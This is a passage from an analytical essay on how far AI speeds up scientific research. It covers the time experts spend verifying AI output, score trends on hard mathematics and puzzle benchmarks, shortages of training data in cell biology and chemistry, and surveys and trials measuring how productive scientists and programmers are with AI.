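The expert can gain or lose more when she makes repeated attempts. Suppose she keeps asking until an answer passes her check, and each attempt is independent. The table shows the average result.

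| Wrong answers that slip through | One attempt | Repeat until an answer passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | loses 3 hours | loses 8 hours |
| 2% | saves 14 hours | saves 44 hours |

In the first row, each attempt has a 30 percent chance of being right and a 7 percent chance of being wrong but passing, so nearly one in five accepted answers (7 in 37) is wrong. In the second row, fewer than one in twenty are wrong, and repeated attempts help a lot. Real gains would be smaller, because a model's attempts at the same problem are not fully independent. The calculation helps explain why making many attempts works in mathematics, where Lean brings e close to zero, and why it would be dangerous in a field where experts often miss mistakes.

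OpenAI used a similar calculation in *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work such as reports and spreadsheets. The tasks took experts 404 minutes on average. GPT-5 was 90 times faster, but an expert then needed 109 minutes to review its output. GPT-5's work beat the human version 39 percent of the time. If the expert redid the rest from scratch, the whole process was only 1.12 times as fast as working alone, and with the older GPT-4o it was slower.

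Starting again from scratch is a harsh assumption, because experts could repair many of the drafts. Lijo calculates that the process would be 3.56 times as fast if bad drafts took no time to fix, so the true speedup lies between 1.12 and 3.56. A better model would raise the lower end, but even a perfect, instant model could not exceed 404/109, or about 3.7, unless review also became quicker. *GDPval* leaves out the harm from mistakes that the reviewer misses, so it has no equivalent of e or L.

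L is hard to estimate, since few people know in advance how much time a mistake will waste. Lijo instead calculates how much time a missed mistake would have to waste before the assistant stopped saving time. In the 100-hour example with e at 10 percent, the threshold is about 357 hours. He also applies the method to an experiment in which management consultants did a task chosen to be hard for GPT-4. Without AI, they took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5 percent of the time. With GPT-4 and some advice on prompting, they took 26.2 minutes and were right 60 percent of the time. GPT-4 therefore saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than 47 minutes to correct. In research, correcting a wrong result would usually take far longer, because other people may build on it for months.

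How carefully experts check a model's work also depends on how reliable they think it is, so a misleading success rate can do harm. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked AI-written financial briefs of nine figures each, 30 percent of which contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer was given the correct error rate, it caught every wrong figure. When it was told that only 3 percent of the briefs had errors, it checked about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a mistake. Under the values Lijo had set for checking time and missed errors, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of trouble. Adding a warning to treat the 3 percent as unverified did not help. This was one AI model following the values in its prompt, so people may behave differently. But in Lijo's mathematical model, too, trusting an assistant ten times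 too much usually causes nearly five times as much loss as trusting it ten times too little.

### One score or a trend

Pessimists who expect AI's limits to last need evidence about future models too. A low score in 2025 provides little of that, because optimists also expected that year's models to fail hard tests. The two groups disagree about whether scores will level off or keep rising.

Two difficult benchmarks now have enough past results to compare with those predictions. FrontierMath Tier 4 contains Epoch AI's hardest mathematics problems with known answers, some of which would take a specialist several days. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small, unfamiliar games, all of which people can solve. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal.

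The Tier 4 scores come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, from The Decoder, and from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which made the benchmark, and from The Decoder. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the November figure in his newsletter.

| Benchmark | Date | Model | Score | Version or set-up |
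|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | Best at launch | about 5% | original |
| | Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original |
| | First half of 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original |
| | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | corrected |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | corrected |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best at launch | under 1% | standard |
| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | standard |
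| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | standard |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | standard |

Part of the rise in Tier 4 scores comes from fixes to the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June 2026 update corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. If no model could score on those 19, the highest possible score on the original version was 62 percent, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38 percent could mean that it solved 61 percent of the sound problems. But the same adjustment raises the July 2025 score only from 5 to 8 percent, so most of the improvement since then is real.

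*Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (Epoch, October 2025) examined the benchmark's easier tiers. GPT-5 solved 29 percent of those problems in one run and 46 percent at least once in 32 runs, with each doubling of the number of runs adding less than the one before. Epoch then ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none. These failures were good evidence of a limit for GPT-5 but poor evidence of a limit for AI in general. The same article projected that a model would reach 70 percent in the first half of 2026, and by June Claude Fable 5 had reached 87 percent, though on a corrected version of the benchmark.

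A model's score also depends on how testers run it. On ARC-AGI-3's standard set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every move and could keep only its notes. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score tripled when OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarise older material. With a similar set-up, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9 percent in September, compared with 62.7 percent on the standard one. Although a pessimist could fairly say that the standard set-up is the same for every company, a scientist would use the better one.

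ARC Prize also wrongly predicted before the launch that AI would need many more moves than people even when it solved a game. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, with its reasoning kept, needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96 percent of the levels.

The pessimist's best reply is that these tests were easy to mark. On FrontierMath, a model submits a short program that returns the answer, and a computer checks the answer against the key. ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules and a definite end, and ARC Prize itself says that they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a computer can score, so AI should improve fastest on those tasks, which are also the easiest to build benchmarks for. If so, the list of saturated benchmarks is a kind of selective reporting, because the tasks on which AI improves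 slowly are less likely to have a benchmark.

Easy marking can't be the whole explanation. A computer also marks FrontierMath Erdős, yet GPT-6 Astra scored 3 percent there in the same month that it scored 97.6 percent on Tier 4. The Erdős problems are harder, since nobody had solved them in decades of trying. AI systems have also made progress on proofs that people mark. First Proof (2026), a project run by mathematicians, gives AI systems ten unpublished research problems in each round and has experts grade the answers. Between the second and third rounds, the top score rose from seven correct answers to nine, and the score of OpenAI's model on its own rose from five to seven. With ten new problems per round, a change of two could be luck, but it is in the direction that optimists predict.

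A proof is still right or wrong, even when a person has to check it. The pessimist's reply is more convincing for research in which experts must judge whether a question was worth asking or whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The AI papers that experts rejected are research of this kind, but too few models have attempted the same projects to show a trend. If the optimists are right, those results should improve in the same way, only later. If they don't improve while models keep mastering new closed-ended tests within months, that will be much stronger evidence for the pessimists than any low score so far.

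### Rules both sides could accept

People who disagree about what AI will achieve can still agree on how to test it. They should name the test in advance, as von Hippel did with his nine-loop challenge. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes another example, the "AlphaZero Test" proposed by the number theorist Peter Sarnak. He would give an AI the elementary statement of the Ramanujan conjecture, without outside data or theory, and ask it to decide whether the conjecture is true. Mathematicians have known since the 1970s that it is true, so they can recognise a correct result. In 2025 RAND suggested that an original prediction of "a fundamentally new and important scientific phenomenon", later confirmed by experiment, would be hard to dismiss. That standard is sensible, but it does not define "important".

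The testers should then report every attempt, including its cost and any human help. First Proof publishes the problems, all the answers, the referees' reports and the logs. In its third round, it also began to deduct points for wrong answers, so a system scores better by leaving a problem blank than by guessing. Most benchmarks give zero for both wrong answers and blanks, although a wrong answer can do a scientist far more harm than no answer.

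Results should also include the time spent checking them. GPT-6 Astra's attempt at the ten First Proof problems cost $36. Thirty experts then met for two days to grade the answers from five systems, which is more than one expert-day per answer. They also judged the writing and the citations, so a mathematician checking only whether a proof was correct might need less time, but $36 would almost certainly still understate the real cost. Anyone who says that a model no longer needs checking should show a long record of checks that found no mistakes on the same kind of work. By a standard statistical rule, it takes about 300 such checks in a row to be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent.

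Finally, every reported score should include the date, the version of the test and the set-up. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8 percent. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 percent on the same standard set-up, so quoting the July figure as the state of AI would have understated it by a factor of about ten.

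## How much does scarce training data hold AI back in science?

Pessimists who expect AI's weaknesses to last often blame a shortage of data. Models learn from examples, and science may not have enough of the right kind. Three things could be in short supply:

- measurements of nature, such as the shapes of proteins or the response of a cell to a drug;
- records of how scientists do research, including failed attempts, abandoned ideas and tacit knowledge, which is the know-how that practitioners use but rarely write down;
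- worked examples at research level, meaning hard problems with full solutions.

The remedy depends on which kind of data is scarce. New measurements have to come from experiments, and scientists would have to keep better records of their failures, but a computer may be able to generate worked examples.

### Proteins and cells

AlphaFold had unusually good data to learn from. Its roughly 150,000 measured structures came from the Protein Data Bank, which structural biologists founded in 1971 with seven structures. A common estimate is that determining each structure again would cost about $100,000, or about $15 billion for the whole collection. Every entry pairs a protein's chemical sequence with its measured shape, so AlphaFold could learn to predict the shape from the sequence. DeepMind added to this data by training AlphaFold on its own most confident predictions for about 350,000 other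 sequences.

Biologists have much less data on how cells respond to a perturbation, such as a drug or the silencing of a gene. They can measure the response to silencing a gene by counting RNA molecules in each cell, which shows how active the cell's other genes have become. People have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, so silencing each one in 200 kinds of cell would mean 4 million combinations, not counting drugs or the silencing of two genes at once. Biologists have measured only a small fraction of these combinations.

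A model that predicts how cells respond to perturbations, such as silencing a gene, has to beat some very simple methods. One baseline in *Systema*, a framework for testing such models, is the "perturbed mean". It predicts the average of all the perturbed cells in the training data, whichever gene the biologist silences. This works surprisingly well because cells react to many perturbations in similar ways. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven deep-learning models and found that none did better than deliberately simple methods.

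Whether deep-learning models outperform simpler ones depends partly on the measure. *VCBench* (2026), another set of tests, found that a simple linear model can match the overall pattern of gene activity and still make many mistakes about which genes a perturbation affects. Deep-learning models sometimes do better on measures that focus on those genes. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that the question is still unsettled.

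The Arc Institute, a non-profit biology laboratory in California, runs a yearly competition in modeling cells. In the first, teams predicted the effects of silencing genes in one line of stem cells, with some measurements from the same cells to train on. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that the models did not consistently beat naive baselines, and that almost all had larger average errors than the baselines. The winning team had added simple statistics to its neural network, such as how often each gene changed in the training data.

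The newest result, from a model called CellGemma, is better. Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026) introduced the model, from Google DeepMind and its university partners, in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* on 1 December 2026. CellGemma predicts only how far a response departs from the average, so its training concentrates on what the average-response baseline misses. Two runs of the same experiment never agree perfectly, so Wang and colleagues scored each method by the share of the achievable signal it recovered. Across 32 tests, CellGemma recovered 49 percent, compared with 33 percent for the baseline and 31 percent for the best earlier model of similar breadth.

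The team also used CellGemma to choose compounds that might make thyroid cancer cells easier for engineered immune cells to attack. Some of the compounds worked in the laboratory, though their effects varied between cell lines. The model behind this success had data from 564 million cells, which is a lot by the standards of biology, but the experiments used to fine-tune it covered only 15,905 perturbations. Measuring more cells with the same gene silenced mainly reduces noise and reveals little about the effect of silencing a different gene.

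### A competition on unfamiliar cells

The Arc Institute made the task harder in its second competition. Teams had to predict the effects of silencing 300 genes in three cell lines, and Arc gave them measurements of those cells only in their undisturbed state. Arc's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that this task is closer to what biologists need, because some cells do not multiply outside the body and some diseased cells change when researchers try to grow them.

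The results of the Arc virtual cell competition came out in November. The leading teams all started from real measurements of the same genes in other cells and then adjusted them, according to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese report on the competition. This was possible because public data from one common cell line already covered 277 of the 300 genes. The models mostly failed at the harder task of predicting how the response would differ in a new kind of cell. When the same gene was silenced in different cells, the measured responses had a similarity of 0.55. The top ten models in the validation round predicted similarities between 0.77 and 0.89, so they greatly overestimated how similar the cells are.

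More measurements probably gave the competition's winner its lead. Illumina (2026), which makes DNA-sequencing machines, built its model on its own Billion Cell Atlas, a collection of perturbation experiments in more than 200 disease-related cell lines. It scored 0.440, while the next six teams all scored between 0.315 and 0.335. The teams' methods also differed, so the competition can't isolate the effect of the extra data. It also showed that biologists had already published useful data that most teams had not fully used. The runners-up, two independent researchers, used only public data and spent much of their effort making 222 datasets from 128 studies comparable. They finished ahead of Xaira, a drug company whose model was trained on 37 million cells, many of them from its own experiments.

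### What papers leave out

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) makes the pessimist argument that AI is held back by what scientific papers leave out. Journals prefer positive results to negative ones, and conclusions to the process that led to them, so a model trained on papers learns from a filtered record. More papers won't restore what is missing, because they have been filtered in the same way. Searching the literature doesn't help either, since the model can only find what somebody wrote down.

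Their main example is the search for solid materials that could replace the liquid in lithium batteries. Experienced chemists know which published recipes tend to leave unwanted by-products, which impressive measurements reflect the shape of the sample more than the material, and which families of materials several groups have tried and quietly dropped. Published papers contain almost none of this knowledge. Bisht and colleagues go further than Trehan and Chopra and conclude that a model trained on those papers can't learn when to abandon a hypothesis.

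The filter is certainly strong. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) collects several measurements of it. The clearest comes from psychology, where some journals agree to publish a study before anyone knows the result. In a sample of ordinary papers, 96 percent reported a positive result, but only 44 percent of papers accepted in advance did. Physics has a similar problem. Of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow, 93 percent claimed to beat standard methods, and 79 percent of those claims relied on a comparison with a weak version of the standard method.

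The best-known evidence that unpublished failures matter comes from chemistry. Raccuglia and colleagues (2016) went through old laboratory notebooks at Haverford College and trained a model on nearly 4,000 attempts to grow crystals, including many of these failures. They compared the model with experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new vanadium selenite compounds. The model's choices worked 89 percent of the time and the chemists' 78 percent, so the model's choices failed half as often.

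Bisht and colleagues cite this result for their argument, and it does support the premise that failures contain useful knowledge. But it also suggests that the shortage may be fairly easy to fix, since the model was small and conventional and needed only one laboratory's notebooks. The main limitation is that the model learned about one narrow family of reactions, and nobody knows how many notebooks a general chemistry assistant would need.

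Bisht and colleagues describe two later studies that help with that question. Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues (2022) tried to predict the outcomes of chemical reactions from published records. They had between 37,000 and 190,000 records for each type of reaction, but could not train a useful model. Their models' errors were at least 15 percent, compared with about 5 percent for models trained on experiments that chemists had varied systematically. When they skewed a good dataset toward successes to match the published literature, the correlation between prediction and result fell from 0.78 to 0.49. A few thousand varied examples helped more than another 100,000 similar ones would have.

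Toniato and colleagues (2025) found that failures are most useful when successes are rare. Their model started with 52.9 percent accuracy on a family of reactions. Ordinary training on 22 successful examples raised this to 54.9 percent, while reinforcement learning that also used 748 failures raised it to 58.6 percent. With 220 successes, ordinary training did better than reinforcement learning. The failures were computer-generated, so chemists didn't have to spend years collecting them.

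The other parts of the pessimist argument have less evidence behind them. Bisht and colleagues believe that a model trained on published work will favour the consensus. Their example is Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a pattern in a crystal that the textbooks called impossible and later won a Nobel Prize for it. They think a statistical model would probably have discarded the observation, which may be true, but most of his colleagues rejected it too.

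They also asked 12 language models to propose new hypotheses based on published papers. For materials science papers, ten hypotheses from one model contained the equivalent of 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from different models contained only 3.6, so asking several models adds little variety. But the experiment did not test human scientists, and ten scientists who had just read the same paper might also have similar ideas.

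Bisht and colleagues say that neither larger models nor better software around them will solve the problem. To support the claim about software, they cite a study of more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific fields, in which agents ignored evidence in 68 percent of runs. The reasoning ability of the underlying model accounted for 41.4 percent of the explained differences in success, and the software for only 1.5 percent. This is good evidence that better software would not help much. But it weakens their case against better models, because it suggests that a model with stronger reasoning would do better even with the same gaps in its training data.

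### Learning from checkable answers

Optimists reply that a model needs fewer human examples when a computer can check its work. Go is the clearest example. AlphaGo began by learning from human games, but in 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero entirely on games against itself. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

The same method helps explain why AI has progressed so quickly on open mathematical problems. Mathematicians publish hardly any of their failed proofs, but this shortage has held AI back less than the shortage of recorded failures in chemistry, because a model can produce its own failed proofs and learn from them. Lean identifies the faulty step within seconds. Bisht and colleagues accept this and limit their argument to the natural sciences.

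Reinforcement learning still needs a model that sometimes succeeds. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 16 attempts will contain a success less than 2 percent of the time, so training has almost nothing to reinforce. If it succeeds once in ten attempts, 81 percent of batches will contain a success. Worked examples from people are most useful for raising a model from the first success rate to the second. Research-level examples are scarce because few people can write them and, as the audits of physics benchmarks showed, even experts often get the answers wrong.

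Synthetic data, which a program or a model generates, could fill this gap. Zhang and colleagues, who built the PHYRD benchmark, also turned published papers into 17,577 training problems. In some, the model must decide whether a claim follows from a set of formulas, is consistent with them or contradicts them. In others, the model sees a derivation without its ending and must give the strongest conclusion that the rest supports. Training that included these problems raised the score of their Qwen model, which has 35 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), from 61 to 72 percent on 100 questions from FrontierScience.

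That gain is weaker evidence for synthetic data than it looks. A first round of ordinary fine-tuning had already taken the model to 68 percent. The last four points came from a stage in which the model worked on the generated problems and learned to imitate a much larger model, which scored 75 percent. With the same problems but an older method of imitation, the model reached only 69 percent. On a test of 100 questions, a difference of a few points could easily be luck. The result shows that a small model can nearly match a large one, but it doesn't show that generated problems can improve the best models.

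Synthetic data is more promising when it comes with an independent check. A physics simulator can generate a situation and calculate what happens, so the answer doesn't depend on another language model. Bisht and colleagues, despite their pessimism, recommend this approach. They cite work in which training on simulated physics made a model better at problems from the International Physics Olympiad. But a model can learn from a simulator only the physics that people have built into it, so it won't learn that a material contains an impurity nobody thought to include. When models train on AI-written text without any check, their output becomes less varied from one generation of models to the next.

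### Recording what scientists do

The missing records could also come from laboratories and from scientists' own computers. A robotic laboratory can log every attempt, successful or not, without anyone having to write it up. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which Szymanski and colleagues described in 2023, mixed and heated powders, examined the products with X-rays and used the results to choose its next recipe. It tried about 350 recipes in 17 days. Little more than a third produced the intended material, and the rest were the kind of failures that chemists seldom publish.

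Robots record results more faithfully than people do, but the results still have to be interpreted. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. In some cases its software had mistaken a known compound for a new one. A model trained on those results would have learned from false reports of success.

Tacit knowledge is harder to log, because much of it consists of decisions about what to try next. Karpf, Reth and colleagues tried to capture some of these decisions in *Metacognitive Steering* (2026). Their company, Autopoiesis Sciences, gives scientists an AI assistant and records how they use it, such as when they reject an explanation, return to an old result or change direction. For each of these moments, the team generated a contrasting version in which the scientist takes a different attitude to the same problem.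 They compared how a large open model processed the two versions and used the differences to build a controller that pushes the model towards exploring, working methodically or questioning its assumptions, depending on the stage of the work.

Karpf and colleagues found patterns in the recorded decisions that were too consistent to be chance, which suggests that some tacit knowledge shows up in such records. Their system also found eight security flaws in widely used Bluetooth software, and other people reproduced them. But security flaws are comparatively easy to confirm, so this is little evidence of good judgment in fields where nobody can check the answer quickly. The dataset is also private, and outsiders can't tell how much of the success came from the scientists' decisions and how much from the underlying model. Larger AI companies may have far more records of this kind, since many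 scientists now use their assistants every day, but whether the companies may train on those records depends on what the scientists have agreed to.

### When only an experiment can give the answer

The optimists' reply works best where checking is quick, because reinforcement learning can involve checking an enormous number of attempts. The table shows how long 100,000 checks would take. The times for the first two rows are round numbers for illustration, and the third uses the A-Lab's pace.

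| Kind of check | Time for one check | Time for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A proof checker | 10 seconds | 17 minutes on 1,000 computers |
| A quantum-mechanical calculation of a material's stability | 5 hours | 3 weeks on 1,000 computers |
| A synthesis in a robotic laboratory | about 20 a day | nearly 14 years in one laboratory |

A company can rent more computers in an afternoon, but building more laboratories takes years and a lot of money. The calculation in the second row is also only a proxy, because a material that is stable in theory can still be impossible to make. A single attempt at synthesis by hand can take months.

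Experiments also give a less informative signal than a proof checker. Lean rejects a proof only when it is wrong or incomplete, but a synthesis can fail because the idea was wrong or because the furnace was too hot. Lee distinguishes failures of method from sound experiments with a negative result, and points out that many cases are impossible to classify. A model that treats all these results alike may learn to avoid good ideas that someone tested badly.

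The reply is still partly right, because many useful models need far fewer than 100,000 experiments. Raccuglia's notebooks held nearly 4,000 attempts, which a laboratory working at the A-Lab's pace could repeat in about 200 days. That is practical for one family of compounds, though not for chemistry as a whole. Biologists can also run many experiments at once. For the first Virtual Cell Challenge, Arc silenced 300 different genes and measured about 300,000 cells. The cost of a measurement may therefore limit AI in biology less than the difficulty of keeping the right kinds of cell alive.

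### How the shortage differs between fields

In mathematics and programming, AI has largely overcome the shortage of training data. Models first learned from human examples and now learn from corrections made by computers. The same is probably becoming true in the calculation-heavy parts of theoretical physics, at least where a second method or a simulation can confirm the answer.

Some experimental fields had already collected their data before AI needed it. Protein structure is the best example, and gene regulation may be another. In *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*, Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues trained a model on large atlases of human and mouse cells. At a setting where nine in ten of its answers are right, the model finds twice as many of the genetic variants that change a gene's activity in particular cells as earlier models did.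 Biologists have had years to build such atlases, which record cells without perturbing them.

Data scarcity clearly limits AI in predicting how unfamiliar cells will respond to a perturbation, and in making new materials. DeepMind's system GNoME predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, but other researchers had independently made only 736 of them when DeepMind published the work in 2023. Nobody had tried to make most of the others, so these figures don't give a success rate, but they do show that predictions can accumulate much faster than the experiments that would improve the next model.

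Nobody yet knows how much of AI's poor research judgment comes from missing research records. Machine-learning research should offer the best test, since agents can run experiments on a computer and generate plenty of failures to learn from. Yet the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up good questions too early or settled for weak evidence. Developers may not have trained models on whole projects yet, because such training is slow and the quality of a paper is hard to score. If missing records are the main cause, agents trained on complete research histories, including dead ends, should become noticeably better at deciding when to abandon an idea. If they don't, the main cause is probably something else, and better records alone won't solve the problem.

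## How much more do scientists get done with AI today?

Scientists can benefit from AI without trusting its judgment. They can choose the question and decide when to give up on an approach themselves, and leave the background reading, the code or a first draft to AI. Scientists who use AI report that it saves them a lot of time, and they publish more papers than colleagues who don't use it. But no sound experiment has yet tested whether they also make more discoveries.

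### What scientists report

Two large studies of scientists' use of AI came out in the autumn of 2026, both from companies that sell it. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study for Google, Google DeepMind and a research group at MIT, surveyed more than 600 scientists. On average, they reported saving just under 7 hours a week and spending most of that time on more research. A scientist who works 45 hours a week would then do what used to take about 52 hours, or about 16 percent more.

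The OpenAI study gives a much higher figure. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) followed 1,819 academic scientists who had free access to ChatGPT through an OpenAI programme. The 251 who also answered a survey estimated that they would need 1.9 times as long to do the same work equally well without AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports that this figure is an average over eight kinds of research work. The estimates ranged from 2.83 times as long for writing code to 1.35 times for research administration, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese report on the study.

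The two results are compatible if the factor of 1.9 applies only to work that scientists do with AI. At that rate, a scientist who spends about 8 hours a week on AI-assisted work saves 7 hours, because the same work would otherwise have taken 15. She works no faster during the other 37 hours of her week.

The scientists in the OpenAI study used ChatGPT mostly for reading and writing, which together made up 55 percent of the average scientist's research messages. Only 0.4 percent of the messages asked the AI to carry out a whole project by itself. Google's data look different. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) reports that data analysis and modelling accounted for 42 percent of scientists' interactions with Google's Gemini, and communication for 14 percent. The way of counting may explain part of the gap. Liao and colleagues averaged over scientists, while in a share of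 all interactions, one person who sends thousands of requests about code counts for more than someone who asks for help with an occasional paragraph. (Anthropic has a similar study of 207,000 research sessions, *How scientists use Claude* (2026).)

Most of these requests are small. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* reports that among the fifth of researchers in each field who use the company's products most, only 7 percent of requests were for tasks that would take a person four hours or more. Among other researchers, the figure was half that.

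After about a third of requests, the scientist's next research message in the same conversation asked the AI to clarify, check or revise its answer. This undercounts checking because it leaves out scientists who opened the cited paper or reran the analysis themselves. In the survey, 45 percent of respondents named the time they spent checking and correcting output as a difficulty, making it the most common one. It is unclear whether they subtracted that time when they estimated how much time AI saved them.

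In the OpenAI study, 98 percent of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. This is the study's most quoted result, but it is a forecast. Respondents imagined an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, and about 72 percent thought AI would bring it forward by at least three years, which would make the pace at least 1.4 times as fast. Mathematicians and statisticians were the most optimistic, with 31 percent expecting the discovery within three years. Only 10 percent of engineers did, perhaps because they have to build and test things.

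### Who paid and who answered

*AI in Science* has 18 authors, 15 of whom hold posts at Google or DeepMind. The OpenAI study has three authors, who all work for the company, one of them as a paid contractor. These ties don't make their numbers wrong, and both teams published findings that are awkward for their employers. Codreanu and colleagues, for example, report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a tilt toward safer questions.

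The choice of respondents is a bigger problem. The scientists in the OpenAI study had applied for free access to ChatGPT, so they already expected it to be useful. Only about one in seven answered the survey, and those who found the tool disappointing probably had less reason to respond. The study also had no comparison group working without AI. In *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, 许 (2026) quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who doubts the reported gains because he thinks people are bad at judging their own productivity and AI enthusiasts are worse at it than most.

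A scientist estimating how much time AI saved her has to guess how long the job would have taken without it. She may also count work that she would never have done by hand. If AI draws twenty versions of a graph in a minute, and she would have drawn only two herself, she has saved the time it would have taken to draw two. Hassabis's "billion years of PhD time" also counts work that people would never have done by hand, on a much larger scale.

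### The programmers who thought they were faster

The best evidence that such estimates can be badly wrong comes from software. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial in the first half of 2025 and described it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one.

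The programmers took 19 percent longer to finish the tasks with AI than without it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20 percent.

A job that would have taken 60 minutes without AI took about 71 with it. A programmer who believed AI had saved him 20 percent of the time must have thought the job would have taken 89 minutes without it. He overestimated the benefit by a factor of 89/60, or about 1.5. If the scientists in the OpenAI study overestimated by the same factor, their estimate of 1.9 should really be about 1.3. The factor need not be the same, since they used much better models on different work, but a correction of that size is clearly possible.

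METR repeated the trial with newer tools from late 2025 and no longer found a slowdown. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) reports that programmers from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, though the plausible range ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For newly recruited programmers, the estimate was 4 percent less, with a range from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

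METR thinks these figures understate the benefit. Many programmers no longer wanted to take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who did take part said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI helps most. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but that its data could not show by how much. Similar trials with scientists will face the same difficulty, and it will get worse as the tools improve.

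### Experiments with scientists

A few experiments have studied scientists directly, though none has timed their research as METR timed programming. The largest, *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), randomly split 31,020 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) into two halves. In the summer of 2024, scientists with a paper in one half received an email with a link to AI-written comments on it, along with suggested titles and a grammar check. Those in the other half received nothing.

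Over the next month, papers in the first group had 12.55 percent more revisions. Because few authors revise a preprint in any given month, this amounted to 0.005 extra revisions per paper, or one for every 200 papers.

The effect appeared mainly among authors who were early in their careers, less well known or based in countries where English is not an official language. In the last group, revisions rose by about 20 percent, while the estimate for papers with an author in an English-speaking country was close to zero. Wang and colleagues plausibly suggest that AI feedback helps most where scientists have few colleagues to ask.

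The random assignment makes it fairly certain that the emails caused the extra revisions. But the comparison group got no email, so part of the effect could come from the reminder rather than the comments. Many recipients probably never opened the link, so the effect on those who read the comments may be larger. The experiment doesn't show whether the revised papers contained more knowledge, and it used models from 2024, which were much weaker than today's.

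*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) tested an earlier stage of research. It compared proposals researchers developed with an AI to proposals they developed with another person, and human experts rated the two kinds similarly. An AI that matched a human partner would be useful, because many scientists with a half-formed idea have nobody suitable to discuss it with. But the experiment was small, so the lack of a clear difference doesn't prove that the two are equally good. The two proposals also addressed different questions in 19 of the 20 cases, which makes their ratings harder to compare.

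### Three times as many papers

Publication records cover far more scientists than any experiment could. The largest analysis of them is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* published in 2026. It used a language model to identify which of 41 million natural science papers relied on AI. Against experts' judgments, the model scored 0.875 on a scale that combines two kinds of accuracy. If the two were equal, about one in eight of the papers it picked did not use AI, and it missed about one in eight that did. The papers go back to 1980, so "AI" here mostly means machine learning for analysing data and only recently includes chatbots.

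Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. This difference does not measure the effect of AI, because scientists chose for themselves whether to use it. Large, well-funded groups have more data, more computing power and more students who can program. They would publish more even without AI, and they are also more likely to adopt it.

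Selection of this kind can produce the whole difference on its own. Suppose that over a few years half of all scientists publish 11 papers each, and the other half publish one. Eight in ten of the prolific scientists use AI, and two in ten of the others do. AI has no effect on anyone's output. The average numbers of papers are then

AI users: 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 1 = 9

non-users: 0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × 1 = 3

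The users publish three times as many papers although AI has done nothing for them. (The numbers are invented, and the true effect is probably not zero.)

Hao and colleagues also found that AI use is associated with narrower research. According to Requarth's (2026) summary of the results in *AI won't fix a broken system*, the range of topics studied shrinks by nearly 5 percent, and researchers' engagement with one another's work falls by 22 percent. Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists towards topics that already have plenty of data. Physics World reports that they hope scientists will be given reasons to gather new kinds of data, not just to analyse existing data more efficiently.

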